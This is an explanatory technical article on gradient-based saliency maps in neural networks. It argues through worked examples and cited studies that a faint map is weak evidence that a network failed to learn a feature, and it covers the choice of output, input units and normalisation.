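# Gradient-based saliency maps as evidence of what a neural network has learned

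## What a gradient saliency map measures and what a faint one is taken to show

In machine learning, a saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input on which a trained model's output depends. For an image classifier, the map has the same shape as the image and one number per pixel, with larger numbers shown brighter. In a gradient-based map, each number is the rate at which some output of the network changes when that pixel changes slightly. People use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on the object or its background, to find the causes of errors, and sometimes to judge whether the network learned a feature at all. For that last purpose, they treat a faint or nearly black map as evidence that the network did not learn the feature, but whether it is good evidence depends on what the numbers measure.

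### From pixels to logits and back

An image reaches a network as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of a digit at 28 × 28 pixels is 784 brightness values, and a colour photograph has three values per pixel. The network passes these numbers through layers of neurons. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes each neuron as applying a simple function to the previous layer's activations, such as a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

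The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. During training, a loss function compares the probabilities with the true label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, which here is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a fox.

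Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass. It starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer, multiplying by the weight at each connection and by 1 or 0 at each ReLU (1 if the neuron was active, 0 if not), and adding the results where several paths meet. A saliency map uses the same procedure, but starts from one chosen output, usually the logit of a class, instead of the loss, and continues past the first layer to the pixels. The weights stay fixed. The result is the input gradient, which is the derivative of the chosen output with respect to each input value at this particular image.

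### The 2013 map, computed by hand

The idea of explaining a single decision by a local gradient is older than its use on deep networks. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of a class probability at the point in question. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a network with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. Write S(I) for the score of the chosen class on image I, and I₀ for the image under study. Near I₀ the score is roughly linear,

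S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S/∂I taken at I₀,

and the map is the size of each entry of w, without its sign:

M(i, j) = |w(i, j)|.

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three magnitudes at each pixel.

A score with three inputs is enough to see what this does. Let

S = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.2,

and let the input be (0.5, 0.1, 0.8). The score is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.3. The input gradient is (2, −3, 0.5) and the map is (2, 3, 0.5). So x₂ is the brightest of the three, although it moved the score by only −0.3, less than either of the others, and moved it down. The values 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 played no part in the map at all. What the 3 does tell us is that raising x₂ by 0.01 would shift the score by 0.03, more than the same step in x₁ or x₃.

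A gradient saliency map measures local sensitivity, which is how the output responds to a very small change at one input. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a car detector, where sensitivity scores show what would make the image more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows the same thing in a regression example, where the plain gradient gave every linear effect a relevance of about one, regardless of how much the effect had contributed to the individual prediction.

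### Four other rules

An attribution is a number assigned to an input value, or to an internal part of a network, to represent its share in or influence on an output. The input gradient is one way to compute attributions, and four others are also common.

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by its input value, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain it in *Not Just A Black Box* as a first-order estimate of how setting that input to zero would change the output. In the three-input example it gives (1.0, −0.3, 0.4), which sums to the score minus its constant.

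Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, need a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of features (often a black image). The rule averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

The attributions then add up exactly to S(x) − S(x′), a property known as completeness.

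SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image:

(1/n) · Σ ∂S/∂x at x + noise.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and they saw little change in the saliency map when they averaged over more than 50 noisy copies of the image.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of the last convolutional layer, each of them a coarse grid showing where in the image one learned filter responded. They weight each grid by its average gradient and keep the positive part of the sum:

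αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ),

where Z is the number of cells in the grid, 14 × 14 in the networks they used.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish local attributions, which describe the effect of an infinitesimal change around the input, from global ones, which describe the effect of a feature compared with a baseline. They give the example of a model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, for two investments. The local attributions are 1.05 and 10. For someone who put 10,000 into the first investment and 100 into the second, the global attributions are 10,500 and 1,000. Both answers are correct, but they rank the investments in opposite orders. A recent survey, Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, makes the more general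 point that every attribution method rests on assumptions, so its values can be interpreted only together with the choices behind them.

### What "learned" can mean

The claim that a network has learned a feature covers at least three claims, and each calls for different evidence.

A feature is encoded if someone can recover it from the network's internal activations. It is used if removing or changing it alters the network's outputs on realistic inputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tested for use in this sense by covering parts of an image and observing the classifier's output. The output is locally sensitive to a feature if a very small change in that feature, at one given input, changes the output. The input gradient measures only this last property.

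A toy network pulls the three apart. Suppose it scores digits for being a 9 from three measurements: x₁, the ink that closes the top of the digit; x₂, the slant of the stroke; and x₃, the brightness of a corner pixel that is black in every image anyone will ever feed it. It has three hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(1 + x₃),

and its score is S = 1 − h₁ + 0·h₂ + 0.3·h₃. For a well-closed, slanted 9 with x = (2, 1, 0) the score is 1.3.

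| Input | Encoded? | Used? | Input gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁, closed top | yes: h₁ is zero only if the top is closed | yes: opening the top (x₁ = 0) cuts the score from 1.3 to 0.3 | 0 |
| x₂, slant | yes: h₂ equals it | no: the score gives h₂ a weight of zero | 0 |
| x₃, corner pixel | nothing to recover, since it never varies | no, on realistic images | 0.3 |

Only the corner pixel is bright on this map, though it has no bearing on any real decision. The closed top, which contributes nearly all of the score, is black. Its part of the score is the one-neuron example that Sundararajan and colleagues use to illustrate what is generally called saturation. A bright corner like this could also occur in a real network. In ordinary gradient training, the update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weight on a pixel that is always zero gets no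 update from the data and may keep its random starting value.

### The inference from a faint map

The thought that a visualisation can expose a failure to learn has been around since the early work on these methods. Smilkov and colleagues, in their introduction, credit a technique called deconvolution with having helped researchers find neurons that "failed to learn any meaningful features", which then led to a better network. Deconvolution shows what excites a particular neuron inside the network, so that was a judgement about neurons. Carried over to saliency maps of a class score, the reasoning needs more steps:

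1. The map is faint on the feature.
2. A faint map means that the output has low local sensitivity to the feature.
3. Low local sensitivity means that the network does not use the feature.
4. If the network does not use the feature, it has not learned it.

These premises entail that the network has not learned the feature, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2 links a picture to a derivative, but the picture's appearance depends on someone's choice of output, input units, attribution rule and colour scale. In the toy network, premise 3 fails for the closed top and premise 4 fails for the slant. Premise 4 depends partly on what "learned" means, though. If it means "used", premise 4 is true by definition, but the conclusion is then only that the network does not use the feature, which still depends on premise 3.

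The conclusion people draw also depends on where the map is faint. Faintness across the whole map, compared with a map from another image or network, reflects the size of the gradient and does not single out any feature. Multiplying the score by one hundredth makes every entry of the gradient a hundred times smaller but leaves the order of the pixels unchanged. Even so, a map that is faint all over can easily be taken to show that the network learned little of anything. If the map is bright in places and faint only on the feature a person expected to see, rescaling the score cannot explain the contrast, because it changes every entry by the same factor. The conclusion is then narrower, that the network relies on something else in this case, and it also assumes that the task requires the expected feature.

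Simonyan and colleagues wrote that a saliency map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, and they did not treat the dim parts as parts their network had missed. They therefore used colour segmentation to spread the bright region over the rest of the object before drawing a box around it.

### Where the inference works

The reasoning is appealing because it is very nearly right for a linear model. If S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the gradient with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ at every input, so local sensitivity is the same as sensitivity everywhere. Setting xᵢ to zero changes the score by exactly wᵢxᵢ. If wᵢ is zero, the model does not use that input, and it has no hidden layer that the input could affect. Premises 2, 3 and 4 therefore hold, except for the problem of units. As the example of the two investments shows, a small weight on a large input can still contribute a lot to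 the score.

The choice of rule matters much less for a linear function. Gradient × input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and removing one input at a time all return wᵢxᵢ. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) shows in an appendix that SmoothGrad returns the gradient unchanged, because adding noise to the input of a linear function does not change its slope.

Simonyan and colleagues start from this case, noting that in a linear score the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. They then say that this reasoning cannot carry over directly to a deep network, whose score is highly non-linear, so they use a linear approximation around the image I₀ instead. That approximation supports statements about small changes near that image. Premise 3 is about removing the feature, which is usually a large change, so the approximation does not support it.

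A saliency map also takes only one backward pass to compute and needs no annotation beyond the class labels. Its bright regions tend to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and got 46.4 per cent top-5 error with a network trained without any boxes, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. This is decent evidence about bright regions but very little evidence about dark ones, since a map can be used to locate an object even when half of the object is dark.

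### A misread 4

A small study of handwritten digits shows the inference in use. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained networks with a single hidden layer of 2 to 64 ReLU neurons to tell pairs of digits apart, from an easy pair (0 and 1) to a hard one (4 and 9). The output is a single sigmoid neuron, the two-class equivalent of softmax. On 4 and 9, networks with fewer than 12 hidden neurons did badly, and Kumar writes of their "inability to learn meaningful features". Kumar bases this claim on low F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) and on losses that stopped falling, not on saliency maps, so it is not an example of the inference above.

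The maps come from a network that has 24 hidden neurons and performs well. For a 4 that the network classified correctly, Kumar finds bright pixels on the vertical stem and the horizontal cross-bar, and takes this to confirm that the network "learned a semantically meaningful feature detector". For a 4 that the network misclassified as a 9, he writes that it "assigned low importance to the horizontal cross-bar" and so in effect ignored the most important feature separating the two digits. Under a heading that includes the words "smoking gun", he calls this map "direct visual evidence" that a failure of attribution caused the error.

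The study goes no further than premise 3. It can hardly go on to premise 4, because it reports that the same network's saliency map for another 4 highlighted the cross-bar. It claims that the network had learned the bar but made the mistake because it failed to use it this time.

Kumar's published code adds 0.01 to one pixel at a time and records the absolute change in the network's prediction, apparently the sigmoid's output probability. This is a finite-difference version of the input gradient, using 785 forward passes instead of one backward pass. A dim cross-bar therefore means that brightening a single pixel of the bar by 0.01 barely changed the prediction. The map does not establish what the network would have predicted without the bar.

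Because the network has a single hidden layer, the gradient at pixel i is a factor common to all pixels times Σ vⱼwⱼᵢ, summed over the hidden neurons that are active on that image. Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from pixel i to neuron j, and vⱼ is the weight from neuron j to the output. Two 4s that activate the same neurons must therefore have the same map, except for overall brightness. The difference that Kumar calls a shift in attention arises because some of the 24 hidden neurons are active on only one of the two images.

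Kumar reports that the map of the misread 4 was bright on the upper part of the stem and on the empty space beside it, and treats these as ambiguous regions. But the bottom of a 9's loop is commonly where a 4 has its bar, so the two often differ in handwriting by whether the top is closed. Ink in the empty space near the upper stem could therefore turn a 4 into a 9. The study does not rule out that the network was sensitive there because it had learned this distinction, and misread this 4 because the top was nearly closed.

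The paper's other measurements provide little evidence about the cross-bar. A plot of the hidden activations shows 4s and 9s in two well-separated clusters, which is evidence that the network encodes the class. Blacking out a random 7 × 7 patch of each image left the 24-neuron network with a mean F1 score of 0.847, but this tests the network's use of whatever the patch happened to cover. Nobody covered the cross-bar specifically, and the "smoking gun" is one image, with no count of how often the bar is dim on 4s that the network classifies correctly.

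## Which output is differentiated: logit, probability or loss

Kumar's digit maps show changes in a probability, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a class score before softmax. People call both saliency maps. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, note that the original Grad-CAM uses logits but some implementations use probabilities. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), on text classifiers, treats logit gradients and probability gradients as separate methods and says that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had measured what difference the choice makes. The two gradients can differ in size by many orders of magnitude.

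### Two classes

Take a network with two logits, z₁ and z₂, and write d = z₁ − z₂ for the logit difference. Softmax then reduces to the sigmoid function, and the probability of class 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

Its derivative with respect to d is exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d))², which equals p(1 − p). By the chain rule, for any input value x,

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂d/∂x.

The second factor is the network's response to that pixel. The first is the same for every pixel and depends only on confidence. If class 1 is the true class, the loss is −log p, and its gradient has a similar form:

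∂L/∂x = −(1 − p) · ∂d/∂x.

| Logit difference d | Probability p of the true class | Factor in the probability gradient, p(1 − p) | Factor in the loss gradient, 1 − p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −20 | 0.000000002 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

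A probability map fades whenever the network is confident, even if it is wrong, while a loss map fades only when the network is confident and correct. Loss maps are therefore faintest for the images the network has learned best. They would be bright for misclassified images and nearly black for correctly classified ones, even if ∂d/∂x were identical for both.

The factor rescales the whole map, so it does not change which pixels are brighter than others. Confidence could therefore explain why the map of one 4 is fainter overall than the map of another, but not why the cross-bar of Kumar's misread 4 was dimmer than its stem.

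In practice a computer may return 0 instead of the 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so adding exp(−20) to 1 gives exactly 1. The sigmoid output p then rounds to 1, which makes 1 − p and every entry of the map 0. The probability of the other class is still computed as 2 × 10⁻⁹, because floating-point numbers lie much closer together near 0 than near 1. Differentiating that probability gives a tiny but nonzero map, although in exact arithmetic the two maps differ only in sign.

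*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the threshold for this rounding at a margin (d, when there are two classes) of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, it is only 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.996. The paper also shows that in a standard softmax with several outputs, only the derivative for the largest logit rounds to zero, while the others stay positive. With logits of 9, −9 and −9 and the first class as the target, standard library functions return a loss of exactly zero and a zero gradient for the first logit. A map computed from that loss would still show a pattern, but it would combine the gradients of the two rival logits and leave out the logit of the class it is supposed to explain.

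### More than two classes

With any number of classes, raising logit zᵢ by a small amount changes the probability of class c at the rate p_c(1 − p_c) if i is c itself, and −p_c·pᵢ otherwise. Lerma and Lucas add these effects up with the chain rule:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ · ∂zᵢ/∂x).

Since the probabilities sum to 1, this is the same as

∂p_c/∂x = p_c(1 − p_c) · Σ wᵢ · ∂(z_c − zᵢ)/∂x, with wᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − p_c),

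where the sum runs over the rival classes and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. So the two-class factor is back, now multiplying an average of logit differences in which the likeliest rival counts most. For the picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the cat map is 0.73 parts cat against dog and 0.27 parts cat against fox, all multiplied by 0.22. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, when c is the true class, is the same average multiplied by −(1 − p_c).

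The saliency map for a class's logit can look very different from the map for its probability. Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and a patch of fur raises all three logits at the same rate. The patch is bright in the cat logit's map and black in the cat probability's map. Both maps are correct, because the fur raises the cat logit but doesn't help separate cats from dogs and foxes.

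### The scale of the logits

A classifier picks the class with the largest logit, so dividing every logit by the same positive number T, the softmax temperature, changes none of its decisions. With T = 2, a logit difference d of 20 becomes 10, and the reported probability p drops from 0.999999998 to 0.99995. The factor p(1 − p) grows about 22,000-fold and ∂d/∂x halves, so the probability map becomes about 11,000 times larger, even though the hidden layers are unchanged.

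The scale that a network's logits reach in training has little to do with the features it has learned. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113, without weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights). Once a network classified every training example correctly, the updates mostly scaled up its logits, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. This continued until the correct-class gradient was exactly zero for a large fraction of the examples and learning stopped. If longer training alone can make a network's probability maps fainter, a faint map is at least as compatible with too much training as with too little.

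Exact zeros may be rare in practice, since Barron and colleagues describe margins as extreme as those in their experiments as uncommon in standard large-scale training. But the factor shrinks long before rounding produces a zero. At a probability of 0.993, it is already 1/38 of its value at 0.5.

With more than two classes, changing the temperature also changes the weights wᵢ. A higher temperature spreads them more evenly over the other classes, so the map's pattern can change as well as its brightness.

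### Accurate networks with vanishing gradients

Security researchers ran into the same problem with defensive distillation, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed as protection against small, deliberate changes to an image that cause a classifier to err. The method trains a network with its softmax at a high temperature, then uses that network's output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature. The second network is then run at a temperature of 1.

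On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 80.95 per cent for the ordinary network and 81.39 per cent after distillation at T = 20. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.37 per cent at any temperature tried, but the gradients of the probabilities nearly disappeared. After distillation at T = 100, their mean size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. The paper interpreted this as a real loss of sensitivity to small changes in the input.

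*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) traced the zero gradients of distilled networks to the size of their logits. During training, a softmax at temperature T = 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. They stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. The absolute values of an image's logits added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 without distillation. At that scale, the softmax assigns nearly all the probability to one class, and the gradients of both the probabilities and the loss round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by T again restores the gradients. Small changes to an image could still alter the distilled networks' decisions, so the zero gradients did not mean that the networks had become insensitive to their input.

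These networks classified about as well as ordinary ones, which is strong evidence that they had learned features. Saliency maps of their probabilities would still have been black for most of the test set.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Differentiating a logit avoids the confidence factor, since a logit comes before the softmax, but it has a different problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) describe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding any function g(x) of the image to every logit leaves the differences between logits unchanged. Softmax depends only on those differences, so the probabilities, decisions and losses stay the same for every image, as do the gradients of the probabilities and losses. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g, which can be anything.

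Now let g, the function added to every logit, be minus the cat logit. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 0, −1 and −2. The cat logit is now zero for every image, so its gradient is zero everywhere. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM also give all zeros for that logit, because they multiply or average its gradients.

The final layer normally computes each logit as a weighted sum of hidden features plus a constant, so subtracting the cat's weights and constant from those of every class sets the cat logit to zero for every image. Statisticians routinely do the equivalent when they fit a multinomial logistic regression with one class as the reference, whose score they fix at zero. The edited classifier has the same hidden features and recognises cats exactly as well as before. A network that has learned a class can therefore still produce a completely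 black map for that class's logit on every image.

A shift can also make a map highlight a region that plays no part in the decision. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet photographs. They summed the activations in the top left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. In their examples, Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog, while maps of the probabilities did not change.

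### Why ordinary logit maps have structure

To try to explain why logit gradients so often trace the object when they could be arbitrary, Srinivas and Fleuret treated exp(zᵢ(x)), divided by a constant, as the joint probability density of image x and class i. Bayes' rule then gives the usual softmax probabilities, so every softmax classifier contains an implicit density model of images. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of logit i is the gradient of the log density of class i, and it points towards images that are more typical of the class under this implicit model. Adding g(x) to all logits multiplies the density of every class at x by exp(g(x)). This changes how probable the image is but not the class probabilities, which are all that training on labels constrains.

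They hypothesised that ordinary logit maps look sensible because the implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term, called score-matching, which pulls the gradients of the log density towards those of the data. Another had a term designed to do the opposite, and a third had a plain penalty on the size of the logit gradient. To check the density model, they generated images of a chosen class by following the logit gradient uphill from random inputs, then measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised that class (the GAN-test).

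| Training | Test accuracy (%) | GAN-test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| With score-matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| With anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| With a gradient-size penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

To evaluate the maps, they replaced each map's lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value and measured how accurate the network remained. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best, while those from the anti-score-matched network did worst and looked the noisiest. The anti-score-matched network was still more accurate than the score-matched one, so map quality did not track classification accuracy.

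In a second version of the test, Srinivas and Fleuret used the maps of all four networks to choose which pixels to delete for the ordinary network. Surprisingly, the maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own map for finding pixels it could do without. This suggests that such maps contain a lot of information about where objects are in photographs, and perhaps less about the particular network.

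The density explanation is less well supported. The gradient-size penalty had the highest GAN-test score even though it is not meant to produce a density model, so the improvement might come from smoother gradients. In Srinivas and Fleuret's own sweep over 20 settings of score-matching, 7 scored below the ordinary network on the GAN-test (in two of these, training had largely failed). They also leave open why ordinary training would align the implicit density with the data, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour small input gradients. The experiment does establish fairly well that something other than accuracy controls how structured a logit map looks.

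### Do such shifts arise in training?

There is a good argument that training would not subtract the cat logit from all the others by accident. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit i is pᵢ minus 1 for the true class and pᵢ for the rest, so these derivatives sum to zero. As Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grokking or Glitching?*, gradient updates in exact arithmetic therefore never change the average of the classes' final-layer weights. If that average starts near zero and stays there, the average logit hardly depends on the image. Each logit is then, up to a constant, the average of its differences from all the logits. Its map is therefore an average of logit-difference maps, and can be blank only if those maps are blank or cancel.

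The argument can fail because Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each weight's update separately, so updates need not sum to zero even when gradients do. Rounding can also stop the gradients themselves from summing to zero. Liu and colleagues show that once the correct-class derivative rounds to zero, the average of the final-layer weights starts to drift, and the drift and the average hidden features reinforce each other until both grow exponentially. Even the logits of correct classes became strongly negative. The result was an unintended, image-dependent shift of all logits, although it took long training without regularisation to produce.

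Lerma and Lucas also show that the loss has a derivative of exactly zero with respect to their added term, so further training would leave the shift in place. Someone who downloads a network cannot tell from its predictions whether it has such a shift.

The reply is probably right for a classifier trained in the usual way for the usual time, where a shift large enough to blank out a map would be surprising. But this is because of the optimiser and the starting weights, which have little to do with what the network learned. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients altogether. That seems stronger than necessary, because subtracting one logit from another removes the shift.

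### What logit differences repair

The gradient of z_c − z_r, the logit of class c minus that of a rival class r, avoids both problems. Any g(x) cancels in the subtraction, and no factor of p(1 − p) shrinks the gradient or makes it round to zero. Halving all the logits halves this map, whereas it made the probability map 11,000 times larger. In a two-class network with a single sigmoid output, like Kumar's, the input to the sigmoid is already a logit difference, so differentiating that input is enough.

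With more classes someone has to choose the rival, and the choice matters. Cat minus dog can be dark on the fur where cat minus car is bright, and neither map shows that the network has no use for fur. One way to avoid picking a single rival is to differentiate the margin that Barron and colleagues define,

m = z_c − log Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all classes j other than c.

The gradient of the log-probability is the weighted average of logit differences from the softmax formula, without the factor in front, so it keeps the contrast between classes that leads some people to use probabilities. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which reimplemented a method of backpropagating from the softmax output, reports that this contrast ties a map more closely to the actual prediction than a single logit does.

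No output has proved best for every attribution rule. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) chose probabilities for Grad-CAM and related methods, and logits for gradient-based and path-based rules. It also found that the difference between the two outputs shrank as the number of classes grew. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for path methods such as integrated gradients, which are less affected by a vanishing gradient at the input itself.

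A logit difference still has an arbitrary scale, so comparing brightness between two networks remains unsafe. Like any other output, it can also have small ripples that greatly change its gradient, an example that Srinivas and Fleuret give for the loss. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) to the output moves it by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 10, which is enough to hide a real signal. The units of the input still affect the map. If the score of the toy digit network is the logit difference between "9" and "not 9", its gradient on the closed top is still zero, because the flat stretch is in a hidden neuron, upstream of every possible output.

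## Units of the input and the size of the gradient

An input gradient is a change in the output divided by a change in the input, so its size depends on the unit of the input. Image files usually store a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software then divides by 255 to get a brightness between 0 and 1, and often subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation before the image enters the network. Differentiating with respect to any of these three versions of the pixel value gives a map that looks the same apart from its scale.

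### One pixel on three scales

Write r for the stored value, p = r/255 for the brightness, and u = (p − μ)/σ for the standardised value. By the chain rule,

∂S/∂p = (1/σ) · ∂S/∂u and ∂S/∂r = (1/255) · ∂S/∂p.

Let σ be 0.225, a typical value for photographs, and suppose the output rises by 0.5 per standardised unit.

| Scale of the pixel | Gradient | Size of one stored level | Effect of one level on the output |
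| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standardised | 0.5 | 0.0174 | 0.0087 |
| 0 to 1 | 2.22 | 0.0039 | 0.0087 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.0087 | 1 | 0.0087 |

The gradients differ by a factor of up to 255, although the network, the image and the effect of any real change to the image are the same.

If every pixel has the same σ, a change of units only makes the whole map brighter or fainter. But some pipelines standardise each pixel separately, and then a change of units also changes the pattern. Suppose that, across a set of digit images, a central pixel has a standard deviation of 0.4 and a pixel near the edge, which rarely has ink on it, has a standard deviation of 0.01. If both have a gradient of 0.2 per standardised unit, they are equally bright on the standardised map. In the original pixel units, the gradients are 0.5 and 20, so the edge pixel is 40 times brighter on the map. The standardised map is probably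 the better guide to what matters on real digits, because it measures each pixel against how much that pixel normally varies.

Rescaling the input does not change gradient × input, but shifting it does. A pixel with brightness 0.8 scores 0.8 × 2.22 = 1.78 on the 0–1 scale and 204 × 0.0087 = 1.78 on the 0–255 scale. If standardisation first subtracts a mean of 0.4, the score halves to 0.89, and a pixel of exactly average brightness scores zero. The shift does not affect integrated gradients as long as the baseline goes through the same conversion, because they use the difference between input and baseline.

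### Resolution

If we replace each pixel with a k × k block of copies and put a layer in front of the network that averages each block, the new network gives the same output for the enlarged image as the old one gave for the original. Each copy contributes 1/k² of the average, so by the chain rule its gradient is 1/k² of the original pixel's gradient. Enlarging a 28 × 28 digit to 224 × 224 makes k = 8, so a gradient of 0.5 becomes 0.0078.

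Whether the whole map has become smaller depends on how it is measured. The sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm) is unchanged, because there are 64 times as many entries, each 1/64 as large. The square root of the sum of squares (the ℓ2 norm) falls by a factor of 8, and the largest entry falls by a factor of 64.

If the first layer instead reads only the top left pixel of each block, that pixel keeps the full gradient and the other 63 get exactly zero. The enlarged picture looks the same to a person in both cases. In practice, networks trained on larger images do something between averaging and skipping pixels, so 1/k² is only a rough guide to how much fainter their maps will be.

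### Networks that normalise contrast

Some networks rescale each image internally, so that a dim copy of a photograph gives the same output as the original. In symbols, f(ax) = f(x) for every a > 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to pixel i, with the chain rule on the left, gives

a · ∂ᵢf(ax) = ∂ᵢf(x), so ∂ᵢf(ax) = (1/a) · ∂ᵢf(x),

where ∂ᵢf(ax) means the derivative of f evaluated at the image ax. An image with a tenth of the contrast has a gradient ten times as large.

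Holding x fixed and differentiating with respect to a instead gives Σ xᵢ · ∂ᵢf(ax) = 0. At a = 1 this is

Σ xᵢ · ∂ᵢf(x) = 0,

so gradient × input sums to zero over the image, whatever the network has learned.

Both results hold for the function f = (x₁ − x₂)/(x₁ + x₂) with positive inputs. At (3, 1) the output is 0.5, the gradient is (0.125, −0.375), and gradient × input is (0.375, −0.375). Halving both inputs to (1.5, 0.5) leaves the output at 0.5 and doubles the gradient to (0.25, −0.75). The individual attributions are not zero, but they sum to zero, so adding them up gives a total contribution of zero for the image.

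*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) points out that for most ReLU networks without bias terms, multiplying the image by *a* multiplies the logits by *a*. The same two derivations then give different results.

| Network | Output at ax | Gradient at ax | Sum of gradient × input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, no biases | a · f(x) | same as at x | f(x) |
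| Contrast-normalising | f(x) | 1/a times that at x | 0 |

In a ReLU network with biases, the logit is the sum of gradient × input plus a similar sum over the biases, Σ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ. So gradient × input can sum to all of the logit, part of it or none of it, depending on the architecture.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline do not help when a network is exactly contrast-invariant. The gradient at a fraction t of the way from black to the image is 1/t times the gradient at the image, and the average of 1/t over the path is infinite. Evaluating the gradient at n evenly spaced points, ending at the image, gives gradient × input multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This factor is 4.5 for 50 points and 5.2 for 100, and it keeps growing as more points are used. Real normalising layers usually add a small constant to the denominator, which stops the gradient from growing very close to black.

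All of this assumes that the derivative includes the normalisation step. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) normalised the contrast of house-number photographs before giving them to the network. A gradient with respect to those normalised images does not depend on the original contrast.

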